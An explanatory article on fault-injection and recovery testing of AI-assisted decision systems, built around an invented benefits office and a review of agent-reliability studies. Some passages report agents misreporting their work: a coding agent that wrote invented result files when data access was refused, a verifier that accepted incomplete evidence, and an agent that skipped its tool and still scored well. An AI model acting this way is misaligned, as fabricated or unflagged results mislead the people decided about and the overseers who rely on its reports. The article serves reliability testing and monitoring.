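# Fault-injection and recovery testing of AI-assisted decision systems

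## What a recovery test of a decision system checks

An AI-assisted decision system consists of the data, models, rules, software and people that produce a decision with the help of an AI output. Benefits offices, lenders, hospitals and tax authorities use such systems to recommend or make decisions about people. In a recovery test, testers deliberately introduce a fault into the system under controlled conditions, which engineers call fault injection, and observe the decisions that follow. The system may freeze, send cases to human reviewers, switch to a simpler method or mark its output as disputed. It may also carry on and issue wrong decisions that look like all the others. Engineers used fault injection on railway control and video streaming before anyone tried it on language models.

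A decision system should be defined to include its people, so a test that ends at the model's output tests only one component. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the vocabulary that later work on AI systems adopted. They meant it to apply also to systems that include the humans and organisations around the computers.

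### The stages of a decision

The example from here on is an invented benefits office with assumed figures. It receives 1,000 claims a day. Its system settles 950 automatically and refers 50 to human reviewers, who can handle 80 a day.

The data for each claim come from the claimant's form and a table of earnings that the office copies every night from the tax authority. A retrieval step looks up the claimant's row in the table and fetches the benefit rules that apply. The model uses both to produce a recommendation, such as a monthly entitlement. Ordinary software then checks the recommendation, for instance by comparing the amount with the legal maximum or looking for missing fields. Claims that fail a check, or on which the model's confidence is low, make up the 50 that go to a reviewer. Finally, the office sends a letter with the decision and starts the payment, after which any mistake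 affects money the claimant may need for rent.

Experiments seldom cover all of this. The test system in *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) has six components: a router for incoming queries, a retriever, a reranker that sorts what the retriever finds, a language model, a set of tools and an orchestrator that runs the sequence. This models the middle of the benefits office's process fairly well, but it leaves out the reviewer and the letter.

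### From fault to failure

Suppose the copying job runs one night and reports success but writes no new rows. The fault is the stale income table. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

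At first the fault is dormant, because no claim has used the table. In the morning, a woman whose employer halved her hours last month files a claim. The retrieval step fetches her old, higher earnings, and this wrong figure inside the system is an error. The model calculates correctly from that figure and recommends an amount that is too low but plausible enough to pass the checks. The error becomes a failure when the letter leaves the office.

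Many claims that pass through a broken component are still decided correctly. If a claimant's earnings have not changed, the stale row is still accurate. If they have changed slightly without crossing a threshold, the figure is wrong but the decision is right, so the error does not cause a failure. The number of claims that pass through the component is therefore a poor estimate of the number of people it harms, and testers have to follow cases to the end to count those people.

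The labels also depend on where one draws the system boundary. The empty update is a failure of the copying job and an external fault for the decision system. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which one component's failure becomes the next component's fault.

A loud fault produces an error message or a timeout, while a silent fault, like the stale table, produces a plausible but wrong value. Loud faults are much easier to handle because the system has something to react to. Older literature uses "silent failure" differently, to mean that the system delivers no output at all.

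### Accuracy, robustness and recovery

Accuracy testing measures how often a system gets cases with known answers right when everything around it works. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), existing benchmarks for language models that call external tools assume that the tools respond correctly and on time. If the benefits office ran an accuracy test on last year's claims the morning its table went stale, the score would not change, because the test files contain their own earnings figures.

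Robustness testing checks whether a system still gives correct answers when testers deliberately make conditions worse. They leave fields blank, misspell names or send a month's claims in an hour, and ideally none of this changes how the system behaves.

Recovery testing assumes that some fault will get through. It checks whether the system detects the fault, what happens to the cases in progress, and whether acceptable decisions resume and the wrong ones people have already received are corrected. Recovery testing overlaps with robustness testing, and one injected fault can serve for both. If the office's model ignored the stale figure because the claimant's payslips contradicted it, that would count as robustness, while a monitor catching the contradiction and holding the claim would count as the start of a recovery.

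An accuracy test cannot replace a recovery test, because the recovery mechanisms sit idle during it. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes et al., 1993) describes fault injection as a way to test these mechanisms on their own specific inputs, which are faults. It defines a test by four sets. F holds the faults to inject, A the workload that activates them, R the readouts that testers collect, and M the measures they compute from the other three. For the benefits office, F might contain the stale table, A a day's claims, R the logs, referrals and letters, and M the share of wrong decisions that the office stopped.

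In each run, the fault either produces an error or does not. If it does, the system either detects the error or misses it, and then either the service stays correct or a failure follows. A run in which the fault produces no error doesn't test how well the system handles errors. For example, a tester who injects the stale table on a day when no claimant's earnings have changed will record a perfect score, but only because the system had no errors to handle. Arlat and colleagues warn that a run is hard to diagnose if the system misses an error but no visible harm follows, since the error may still be hidden somewhere or an unmonitored mechanism may have removed it.

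In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted the actions of language-model agents (language models that act through software tools) on a controlled database, and kept a record of what the database actually did, separate from the agent software's own log. One version of the software had protection against performing an action twice but lacked the step that compares log and database after a crash. In all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action took effect, this version did not repeat the action, but it left unresolved whether the action had happened. A payment office in that position would not pay anyone twice, but it could not tell whose payment had gone out. The study is a single-author preprint built on 24 constructed cases, and its database did not represent a real financial or medical service, so the exact rates will not transfer, though the distinction between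 avoiding a visible harm and recovering surely does.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a formal framework for safety-critical work, defines a gate as the rule that admits or rejects an AI output o for a given input i. If the gate admits o, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases F(i), the result of a fallback path F, which may be another attempt, manual work, or a human ruling. F(i) may be empty, meaning the fallback produces no output. Rejection only sends the case to the fallback, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will release an output or that the output will be correct. This follows from the definitions, but it is easy to forget when a dashboard reports how many bad outputs the gate caught.

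### Where the method comes from

Fault injection developed in hardware testing. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) describe a tool they built, MESSALINE, which injected faults at the pins of the chips in a working prototype. They used it to test the fault-tolerance mechanisms in part of a computerised railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and in the communication system of Delta-4, a European research project.

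Later researchers injected faults into programs to anticipate the worst outcomes that faulty software could cause. Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016) survey this work in *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*. One aim they trace through its development is representativeness, meaning that the injected faults should resemble those that occur in use.

Netflix took the practice into live operation. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down virtual machines at random during working hours, so that engineers are available if something breaks. Chaos Kong exercises simulate the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned these habits into a method. Engineers first choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, which at Netflix is the number of video streams that users start each second. They predict that this number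 will hold steady under a given fault, then try to disprove the prediction by injecting the fault for a small group of users and comparing them with a control group. In the paper's example, the fault disables the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching, and the fallback is to start the film from the beginning.

Microsoft's engineering guide *Fault Injection Testing* distinguishes fault injection from chaos engineering by purpose. Fault injection checks one condition, while chaos engineering generates new information about a system. In practice, they share tools. Engineers build timeouts, retries and fallbacks into their systems, but Basiri and Hochstein (2019), drawing on experience at Netflix, report in *Automating chaos experiments in production* that it is hard to know whether these will work. Both practices address this difficulty.

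Not all of this carries over to decisions about people. Streams per second measures availability, and the benefits office is fully available even with a stale income table, because it still issues its 1,000 decisions on time. A test that measured only volume would miss the fault, so a recovery test of a decision system needs an independent way to tell right decisions from wrong ones. Similar experiments on live claims could also do more harm. A viewer sent back to the start of a film loses a minute, but a claimant could lose a month's income.

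*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories, covering AI systems from the user-facing service down to the processors. It found discrepancies between the faults that tools simulate and the failures that occur in use. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between cooperating agents, gives the long-standing reason for injecting faults, which is that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first systematic application of chaos engineering to the evaluation of language-model agents. Its comparison of six earlier benchmarks lists only one as including fault injection, and only in part, but the comparison deserves a little caution because its purpose is to show that the new benchmark is novel.

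Most of this evidence comes from agents on benchmark tasks, and few experiments involve consequential decisions. One is *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot on working out value-added tax. In one test, the researchers replaced an agent's finished record with a well-formed but wrong one that cited a plausible but wrong tax rule. The system could recover only if a later step or a consistency check exposed a contradiction. The pilot is small, with about 40 cases, but this fault closely resembles the stale table.

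### One stale table, four responses

Suppose a monitor at the benefits office compares the newest date in the income table with today's date and raises an alarm before the day's first decision. Four things could happen next.

The office could freeze the automated path. This would stop the 950 daily claims before any decision takes effect and keep their state, so that work can resume where it stopped. No wrong letters would go out, but another 950 people would have to wait each day, including everyone whose earnings figure was right. After three days the backlog would be 2,850 claims.

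The system could reroute claims to the reviewers, who have room for 30 more a day. If it sends them all 950 claims each day, the queue grows by 920 a day, so rerouting works here only if the office can pick out the few claims that most need a person. Even then, a reviewer who reads earnings off the same table will confirm the same wrong amount.

It could fall back to a simpler executor, such as a fixed set of rules that takes earnings from the payslips attached to the form. Claims would still be processed, but with cruder results. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) reports that a digital-health study called Oralytics used a similar approach in practice, with a fallback decision taking over whenever the algorithm failed to retrieve the data it needed. That kind of failure is easy to detect, but nothing in the benefits office's table signals that it is stale, and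 a fallback that reads the same table would not fix the problem.

Or the office could issue the decisions with the income figure flagged as disputed. Payments would then start on time, but some would be wrong. The flag helps only if later users respect it, for example if the unit that reclaims overpayments does not treat the amount as settled.

If none of the four responses occurs, the office issues 950 automated decisions a day based on old earnings, plus any reviewed decisions for which the reviewer relied on the table. Each day, more claimants' true earnings differ from those in the table. If the office discovers the fault after ten working days, it has 9,500 automated decisions to recheck, and starting any of the four responses then doesn't correct them. The office has not recovered until someone finds and corrects the wrong decisions.

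The office could combine these responses by rerouting the 30 claims with the most at stake, running the other 920 through the payslip rules, and flagging everything it issues until the table is up to date again. The four responses are not a standard list. Avižienis and colleagues divide error handling into rollback to an earlier saved state, rollforward to a new state free of the error, and compensation, where the system holds enough redundant information to mask the error. Freezing resembles what they call a fail-halt system, and falling back resembles their degraded modes of service. A system may also combine their techniques, trying rollback first and then rollforward if the error persists.

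## Choosing faults and injecting them

A tester at the benefits office could inject many faults besides the stale income table. The tax authority's server could go down, a scanner could misread a payslip, or the rules database could return last year's thresholds. The choice of fault has a large effect on the result. In 2026, two research teams injected faults into tool-using agents on benchmark tasks. One found that performance barely dropped for most models, while the other saw scores fall by 60%. The teams used different models and tasks, but they also injected different faults, which probably explain much of the gap.

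### What goes into a fault model

A fault model is the list of faults that a test injects, with the place, timing, severity and frequency of each. It should also state whether each fault is loud or silent, since the same component can fail either way. If the benefits office split its work among several agents, faults could enter at six places:

| Where the fault enters | Loud version | Silent version |
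|---|---|---|
| Input data | The uploaded payslip will not open | A scanner reads a monthly wage of 1,300 as 1,800 |
| Retrieval | The search for benefit rules times out | The search returns last year's rules |
| Tool call | The tax authority's server refuses the connection | The server returns another claimant's earnings |
| Model response | The model's provider returns an error | The answer arrives cut short but still makes sense |
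| Message between agents | The message never arrives | The message arrives without the claimant's disability status |
| Shared memory | An attempt to save the case notes fails | One agent saves the wrong household size and the others rely on it |

Many published injectors work at the tool call, where one piece of software can intercept everything that passes. Shared memory gets less attention. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) covers faults in shared memory, external services and retrieval, but it proposes a method and reports no experiments.

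A fault's duration determines which responses can work. A transient fault clears by itself, so retrying is enough. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, so the system has to use another source of data, turn to a person or halt. An intermittent fault comes and goes, and it is hard to diagnose because a successful retry can hide it.

Severity is harder to judge, because the same fault can be nearly harmless in one task and fatal in another. *When Messages Go Wrong* compared two faults in the messages between agents, one that altered the content and one that removed part of it. Altered content made 99.6% of runs fail on online-shopping tasks but only 3.1% on software-repair tasks. Missing content made 53.0% of the shopping runs fail and 100% of the repair runs. The repair tasks required explicit evidence for the final answer, so they failed when a piece of evidence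 was missing. A tester therefore has to check how the decision uses a value before judging how severe an error in that value would be.

The office should weight each fault by how often it occurs. Recovering from nine out of ten injected faults means little if the tenth happens every week and the others once a decade.

### Taking faults from incident records

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes, grouped by the part of the system where the failure began. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, the model's generation for 31, tools for 29 and orchestration for 28. The remaining 24 began where components connect, for example when two components encoded text differently.

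The most common single failure mode, at 10.7% of incidents, was a search index that no longer matched the data or the model. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, but incoming queries still went through the old model. For nine days, until a user complained, the search kept returning irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. This resembles the case of the benefits office's copying job, which also reported success.

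In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while it passed all its health checks. This evidence comes from real use, which is rare in this field, but it draws on few sources. Of the 150 incidents, 97 come from 12 open-source projects, with a skew towards LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building software on language models. The other 53 come from a small number of organisations. Paul and Nandy warn that the proportions of failures may differ in fields such as healthcare.

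The way Paul and Nandy selected incidents also affects the 51%. An incident qualified only if someone had documented its root cause and it had either reached users or alerted an engineer on call. This lowers the figure by excluding silent faults that nobody noticed. They also left out most outages at outside providers, which raises the figure because those outages tend to be loud. The figure is good evidence that silent faults are common but weak evidence of their exact share.

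Paul and Nandy then wrote one injection scenario for each of the 23 modes. They reproduced the index problem by swapping the embedding model without notifying the rest of the system, and a chain of timeouts by adding delay in steps of 200 milliseconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure, on a single test system.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* also took the frequencies of its faults from incident records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of 1,774 tool servers, and used a language model to classify each thread by type of failure and duration. Two researchers independently labelled 117 of the threads as a check. Most threads described no failure at all, which left 13,824 usable reports. The weight of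 each fault is its share of those reports:

weight = reports of this type and duration ÷ 13,824

Permanent error messages account for 9,075 reports, so the injector picks that fault about 66% of the time. All error messages make up 71.2% of the profile, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing responses 9.7%.

That 19.1% is far below Paul and Nandy's 51%, partly because the MCP study looks only at what a tool server returns. Paul and Nandy look at whole systems, where a loud fault in one component can become a silent one further on. Programmers who post on a public issue tracker are also more likely to report failures they can reproduce. The MCP researchers acknowledge this bias, which probably partly explains why 91.3% of their profile is permanent faults, since few people would report a timeout that cleared a second later. They call the profile a stress test because its weights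 describe what people report.

The benefits office would do better to start from its own records, such as failed copying jobs, successful appeals and corrected payments. These records would still miss faults that nobody had noticed or that had not happened yet. To look for such faults, Paduraru and colleagues propose that the tester write a rule the system must never break, such as requiring a check before every payment. Software then tries combinations of small disturbances and faults until one breaks the rule or a fixed search budget runs out. This search does not show how often the faults it finds occur.

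### How an injector works

An injector is software that sits between two components and interferes with what passes between them. MCP-Injector, the tool from the MCP study, behaves like a tool server towards the agent and like an agent towards the real tool server. Neither needs any modification. For each call it goes through four steps:

1. It reads the name of the tool, the arguments and the context.
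2. It decides whether to inject a fault, and which one, from the fault profile, the state of any fault already under way, and a random number.
3. It forwards the call, delays it, answers with an error, or alters the real tool's response.
4. It writes what it did to a log.

The tester sets the random seed, so the same seed and sequence of calls produce the same faults. The agent's behaviour can still vary between runs.

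Suppose the benefits office wants to reproduce its stale table this way. The injector lets the model's request for a claimant's earnings through, then replaces the current figure in the response with last month's. It must return the same old figure on every call about that claimant. Random amounts would differ between calls, and the system might catch a contradiction that a real stale table would never produce. MCP-Injector's content faults are cruder. They replace random characters, substitute words or change a number's data type, and a simple check would flag some of the results.

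MCP-Injector can return an error without contacting the real tool, so the tool takes no action. If a payment goes out just before the connection drops, the error message may be the same, but repeating the payment pays the claimant twice. To test that fault, the injector has to let the payment go through and then suppress the confirmation.

Testers also need to know which part of the run each fault affected. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that selects faults by place, phase of work and agent, and records each fault on the same log entry as the call it disturbed. For example, a tester can delay one handover from a planning agent to a coding agent and follow what happens next.

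A scheduled fault may never take effect, because a run can end before it reaches the chosen point. *When Messages Go Wrong* checked for this by comparing each message before and after injection. It found that 318 of the 16,200 scheduled faults never took effect, and excluded those runs from the analysis.

In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs under the fault profile received no fault, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs increases the average drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. One agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using the converter, and the language model that graded the answers gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A benefits system that guessed a claimant's earnings would look equally resilient by that measure.

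The injector itself may change how a system behaves, for instance by slowing it down. The MCP researchers therefore ran every task three ways: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. They found no significant difference between the first two. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) likewise pairs its faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same inputs. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, contains 275 runs across five agent systems and ten types of fault, and is designed to test whether a run's records are enough to locate the fault.

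### A retry loop that does most of the recovering

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks: GAIA, which contains general questions that require web searches and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. One of its twelve reliability measures is an agent's accuracy under faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully", but noted that their tests cover only some of the disturbances that agents face in practice.

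Their injector gives each call a 20% chance of a fault, chosen from seven types: timeouts (30%), server errors (25%), rate limits (20%), network errors (15%), truncated responses (5%), malformed responses (3%) and empty responses (2%). The first four types, which make up 90% of injected faults, are obvious when they occur. None of the seven replaces a correct value with a plausible wrong one.

The paper's description says that the agent may then retry up to three times. In the published pseudocode, however, the retry loop sits inside the injector's own wrapper around the call. The wrapper makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and it pauses for a fraction of a second after each failed attempt. The agent sees a fault only if all three fail. The chance of this on any call is

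0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Of 10,000 calls, 2,000 receive an injected fault. The wrapper clears 600 of these faults on the first attempt, 700 on the second and 490 on the third, which removes 89.5% of them before the agent can react. About 21 of the 210 that reach the agent would be truncated, malformed or empty responses, or roughly one in every 500 of the 10,000 calls.

This means a model could score near the cap with almost no ability to recover from faults. An agent that makes ten calls in a task would meet at least one fault in 89% of tasks if every fault reached it, but the wrapper reduces this to 19%. When a fault does get through, the agent can call the tool again, and the new call has a 97.9% chance of succeeding.

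A live system may well have its own retry software, and it would be fair to count that software's successes as the system's. But the success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are test settings that aren't based on measured outages. Testers could avoid the problem by reporting how many faults they injected, how many the retry software cleared, and how many the agent faced. With this injector, at most 10.5% of the faults could test the agent.

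### Results from faults that reach the agent

At the other extreme, once a permanent fault in the MCP study is active, every later matching call fails, so retrying does not help. The researchers ran 25 tasks on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks, a total of 1,350 runs. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so most agents completed their work but produced worse results.

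The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score under faults than the smaller one. The estimate is imprecise and covers only one family of models, so scale could still help in some cases. The score is also harsh, since an agent that cannot reach its only source of data may be unable to complete the task. In a benefits decision, the right response would often be to say so and stop.

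Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were of the shorter kinds, transient or intermittent. This is partly because such faults were rare in the incident reports, and partly because the injector's schedule made intermittent faults fire far less often than those reports implied. A tester who reads only the fault model would think the experiment covered all three durations.

*ReliabilityBench* has a more even mix of faults. Its medium setting makes 17.5% of tool calls faulty, half of them with timeouts or rate limits and half with partial responses, changed data formats or stale data. The benchmark covers scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and software checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent succeeded. The 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both old models now.

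Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that these figures count only faults with an explicit error message. They don't show whether an agent ever recovered from stale data, which was also injected and can lower the overall success rate.

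The paper also names rate limits as the most damaging fault, because the success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower with rate limits alone than with a mixture of faults. Each condition had 80 runs, so the difference is two runs (75 successes against 77).

*AgentCheck* (2026) made a small comparison of five combinations of model and agent design on twelve types of fault, with ten cases of each. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 cases out of 10, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to execute properly, but only between 4.2 and 5.2 when the tool ran and returned poor data. The first group corresponds roughly to loud faults and the second to silent ones, so a test that contains mostly timeouts may reveal little about how a system handles a stale income table.

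Faults can also affect the model's own response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes AgentChaos, which injects faults into the web connection between an agent's software and the language model it uses. The paper reports that the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. This worst-case figure doesn't show how large the typical fall was.

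### Faults in messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* shows that the point where information goes missing matters a great deal. Its main experiment used 100 benchmark tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents. The researchers could inject a fault into a request for work, a tool's result, or the evidence one agent handed to the next for checking.

In tasks on a website's administration pages, two of the arrangements succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing a tool result, but in none after losing the evidence handed over at the end. The researchers traced 110 of these runs on one model to find out why. In 82 of them, the agent fetched another table after the loss, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. By the final handover, the agents had finished looking things up and could no longer replace what was missing.

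Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. A few of those tasks would have failed without the fault, and some produced the right answer but counted as failures because the evidence was incomplete. Counting incomplete evidence as a failure seems appropriate for a benefits office that has to give reasons for its decisions.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message went missing and zero when the final evidence never arrived. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent assigned to verify it accepted it.

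The third arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% for the other two. It had a second path that carried the evidence directly to the agent making the final decision, and the injector did not alter that copy. The result shows that a separate path helps as long as the fault does not reach it, but the evidence was lost when a fault reached every path. At the benefits office, a payslip sent straight to the reviewer would be a separate path.

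### How the error reaches the model

An agent's response to the same fault can depend on how its software presents the error to the language model. Each time the model acts, it receives the conversation so far as text, which can include failed tool calls. Woo and colleagues varied where the error appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the history, and whether the software added advice, such as to retry or to stop. They tested 13 open models, mostly on constructed tasks.

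In the first study, repeating the call would have cleared some of the errors. When the error stayed in the tool's message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software removed the failed call and restated the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five models almost always did the right thing.

The same change made one model worse at stopping. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, such as denied access. It stopped in none of 60 cases even when the researchers added the sentence "Do not call any tool again", but it stopped in 59 of 60 when they put a new user message after the failed exchange. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original error message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added.

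Woo and colleagues built this last form into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference.

They also gave a coding agent six tasks in which it had to fetch data and write a result file, and made the data service refuse access. Without the change, one model wrote a result file in two of its six runs and another in three of six, and the contents were invented because neither had the data. With the change, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The numbers are small, but a benefits office would want to look for this failure, because the data service's refusal was explicit and the result files gave no sign of it.

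A recovery test should deliver errors in the same form as the live system does. If a tester writes a clear message explaining the fault but the live software passes on a bare error code, the test may measure the quality of the tester's message. In the MCP study, three agent frameworks passed errors to the model differently and lost different amounts of quality, which the researchers treat as only suggestive evidence that the form of an error affects recovery.

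Better delivery cannot help with a silent fault, because a silent fault produces no message. It can also do harm if the message gives wrong advice. In their constructed tasks, Woo and colleagues used tools that only read data, and they warn that telling a model to retry a payment may cause it to pay twice.

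## Detecting a fault before the decision takes effect

A system can respond to a silent fault only if a monitor detects something suspicious in an input, an intermediate result or an output. The longer detection takes, the more people the fault affects. Across the 150 incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability*, detection took an average of 12 minutes for crashes and 4.2 days for silent faults.

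Suppose a fault at the benefits office raises the share of wrong recommendations by 10 percentage points. Over 4.2 days, that gives

1,000 claims a day × 0.10 × 4.2 days = 420 wrong recommendations

Over 12 minutes it gives 0.8, or fewer than one, if claims arrive evenly around the clock.

The 4.2-day average leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, and it may hide a wide range. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in a personal assistant built on language models. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures occurred in real use, but in a single system with one operator, and Wu included only those that had gone unnoticed for a time. At the benefits office, the person reading the output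 would often be the claimant, who sees it only after the decision has taken effect.

### What each kind of monitor misses

The simplest monitor checks error codes. It catches a refused connection, but a success code shows only that a server answered. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that serves language models, points out that engineers have decades of conventions for monitoring distributed systems but none for monitoring whether a model's outputs still make sense. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the news the model was supposed to read. The model then wrote the user a confident analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened, and no monitor raised an alarm.

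Format checks confirm that a result has the required fields and the right data types, but they miss wrong values in a valid format, such as an out-of-date earnings figure. On the test system in *Compound AI System Reliability*, strict type checks between components eliminated 92% of the failures that begin at those boundaries. In 22% of the incidents in the same study, however, the output had a valid format and the wrong content.

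Range checks reject impossible values, such as a negative wage, but they miss a wage of 1,300 that a scanner reads as 1,800, because both are ordinary wages. Freshness checks compare a date in the data with today's date. If the benefits office checks when the copying job last finished, the stale table will look fresh, because the job did run. If it checks the date of the newest row, it will catch the empty update but miss a night when the job copied only half of the records.

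A retrieval-quality gate measures how closely the retrieved documents match the query and stops the process if the match is poor. The gate in *Compound AI System Reliability* required an average similarity of 0.62. In the nine-day incident with the mismatched search index, similarity had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so a gate like this would probably have caught the fault on the first day. It would do little to catch the retrieval of last year's benefit rules, because they use nearly the same words as this year's.

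Semantic validators check whether the content is reasonable, for example whether a value belongs to the expected domain or an answer addresses the question. On the same test system, they caught 81% of the errors that had passed the format checks. Quality gates, which combined the similarity threshold with a check of the answer against the retrieved documents, caught 73% of silent degradation. These percentages come from injected faults on one system, so they are better evidence that such checks help than of how much they would help elsewhere. Checking an answer against its source also fails when the source is wrong. For example, if the model calculates an entitlement from out-of-date earnings, the check will miss the error because the answer agrees with those earnings.

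The gates added a median of 120 milliseconds per request and the validators 80 to 150. A chat service might run them in the background to save time, but then they report a problem only after the answer has gone out. A benefits office can easily wait for the checks to finish before it issues a decision.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors on 2,823 agent runs. Monitoring the agent's behaviour detected only 28% of corrupted content, and adding a check on the content itself raised this to 59%. Dubey concluded that a monitor needs an external reference to detect wrong values that are plausible. At the benefits office, the payslips could serve as that reference. Comparing the answers of several models would not provide one if they all read the same table.

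The office could also send test claims with known answers through the live system. If a fault affects one claim in ten and the test claims resemble real ones, the chance that at least one of n test claims exposes it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The office would need 22 test claims for a 90% chance of detecting the fault. A single fictitious claimant whose earnings at the tax authority change every day could work better, because any missed update would produce a wrong answer. The nightly job has to copy that record in the same way as all the others. In another of Wu's incidents, a component ran without its normal filtering for five days because it could not find a file. Its tests still passed because they put the file where the programmers had wrongly assumed it would be.

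### Missed faults and false alarms

A stricter monitor misses fewer faults but stops more correct cases. Raising the similarity threshold above 0.62, for instance, would block more irrelevant documents along with some useful ones. Better checks can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a monitor that learns its checks from fault-free runs of tool-using agents, keeping only those that held in every run. A check might require that a price is positive, that one date precedes another, or that a result repeats the identifier in the request. The identifier check would detect when a tax server returned another claimant's record, provided the record included that claimant's number. On difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version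 that checked only the format flagged 55% of faults and raised false alarms on 18% of correct results.

Suppose that these rates held at the benefits office, that each of the 950 automated claims involved one earnings lookup, and that ten lookups a day returned a wrong figure. The learned checks would flag eight of the ten and 13 correct claims. The format-only checks would flag five or six of the ten and 169 correct claims. Reviewers can take 30 more claims a day, so they could examine every claim the learned checks flagged but only a fraction of those the format-only checks flagged.

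The rates apply to single tool results, so each additional lookup makes a false alarm on a claim more likely. With three lookups per claim and independent alarms, the learned checks would wrongly flag about 4.1% of correct claims, or 39 a day, which is already too many for the reviewers. On most days the table is up to date and every alarm about it is false. The office therefore needs more than a monitor's detection rate to weigh the delay to people whose claims are in order against the harm to the few whose claims are not.

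Detection rates also depend on how closely the injected faults match what the monitor checks for. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this with faults based on Wu's incidents and designed by someone who had not seen the types of check. Detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text. These were still injected faults on benchmark tasks, but the 46% rate is probably a better guide to how a monitor handles faults that its designers did not anticipate.

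### Whether agents notice faults themselves

A language-model agent reads every tool result, so in principle it could act as its own monitor. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel-booking system and a trading interface. Each faulty trial contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. Another language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

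Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded and nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms that coincided with a fault.

Kraishan also added an instruction to check whether each result was as expected. This made no measurable difference, as models detected wrong values 60.6% of the time before the change and 59.6% after, but only one pair of models received the instruction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate. None of the six models tested is among today's leading models, so the exact rates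 may be out of date.

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. However, agents vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When the agent lost a tool, the recovery rate was 39.9%, clearly below that baseline. For the other three faults, it was between 59% and 61%, which is within ordinary variation.

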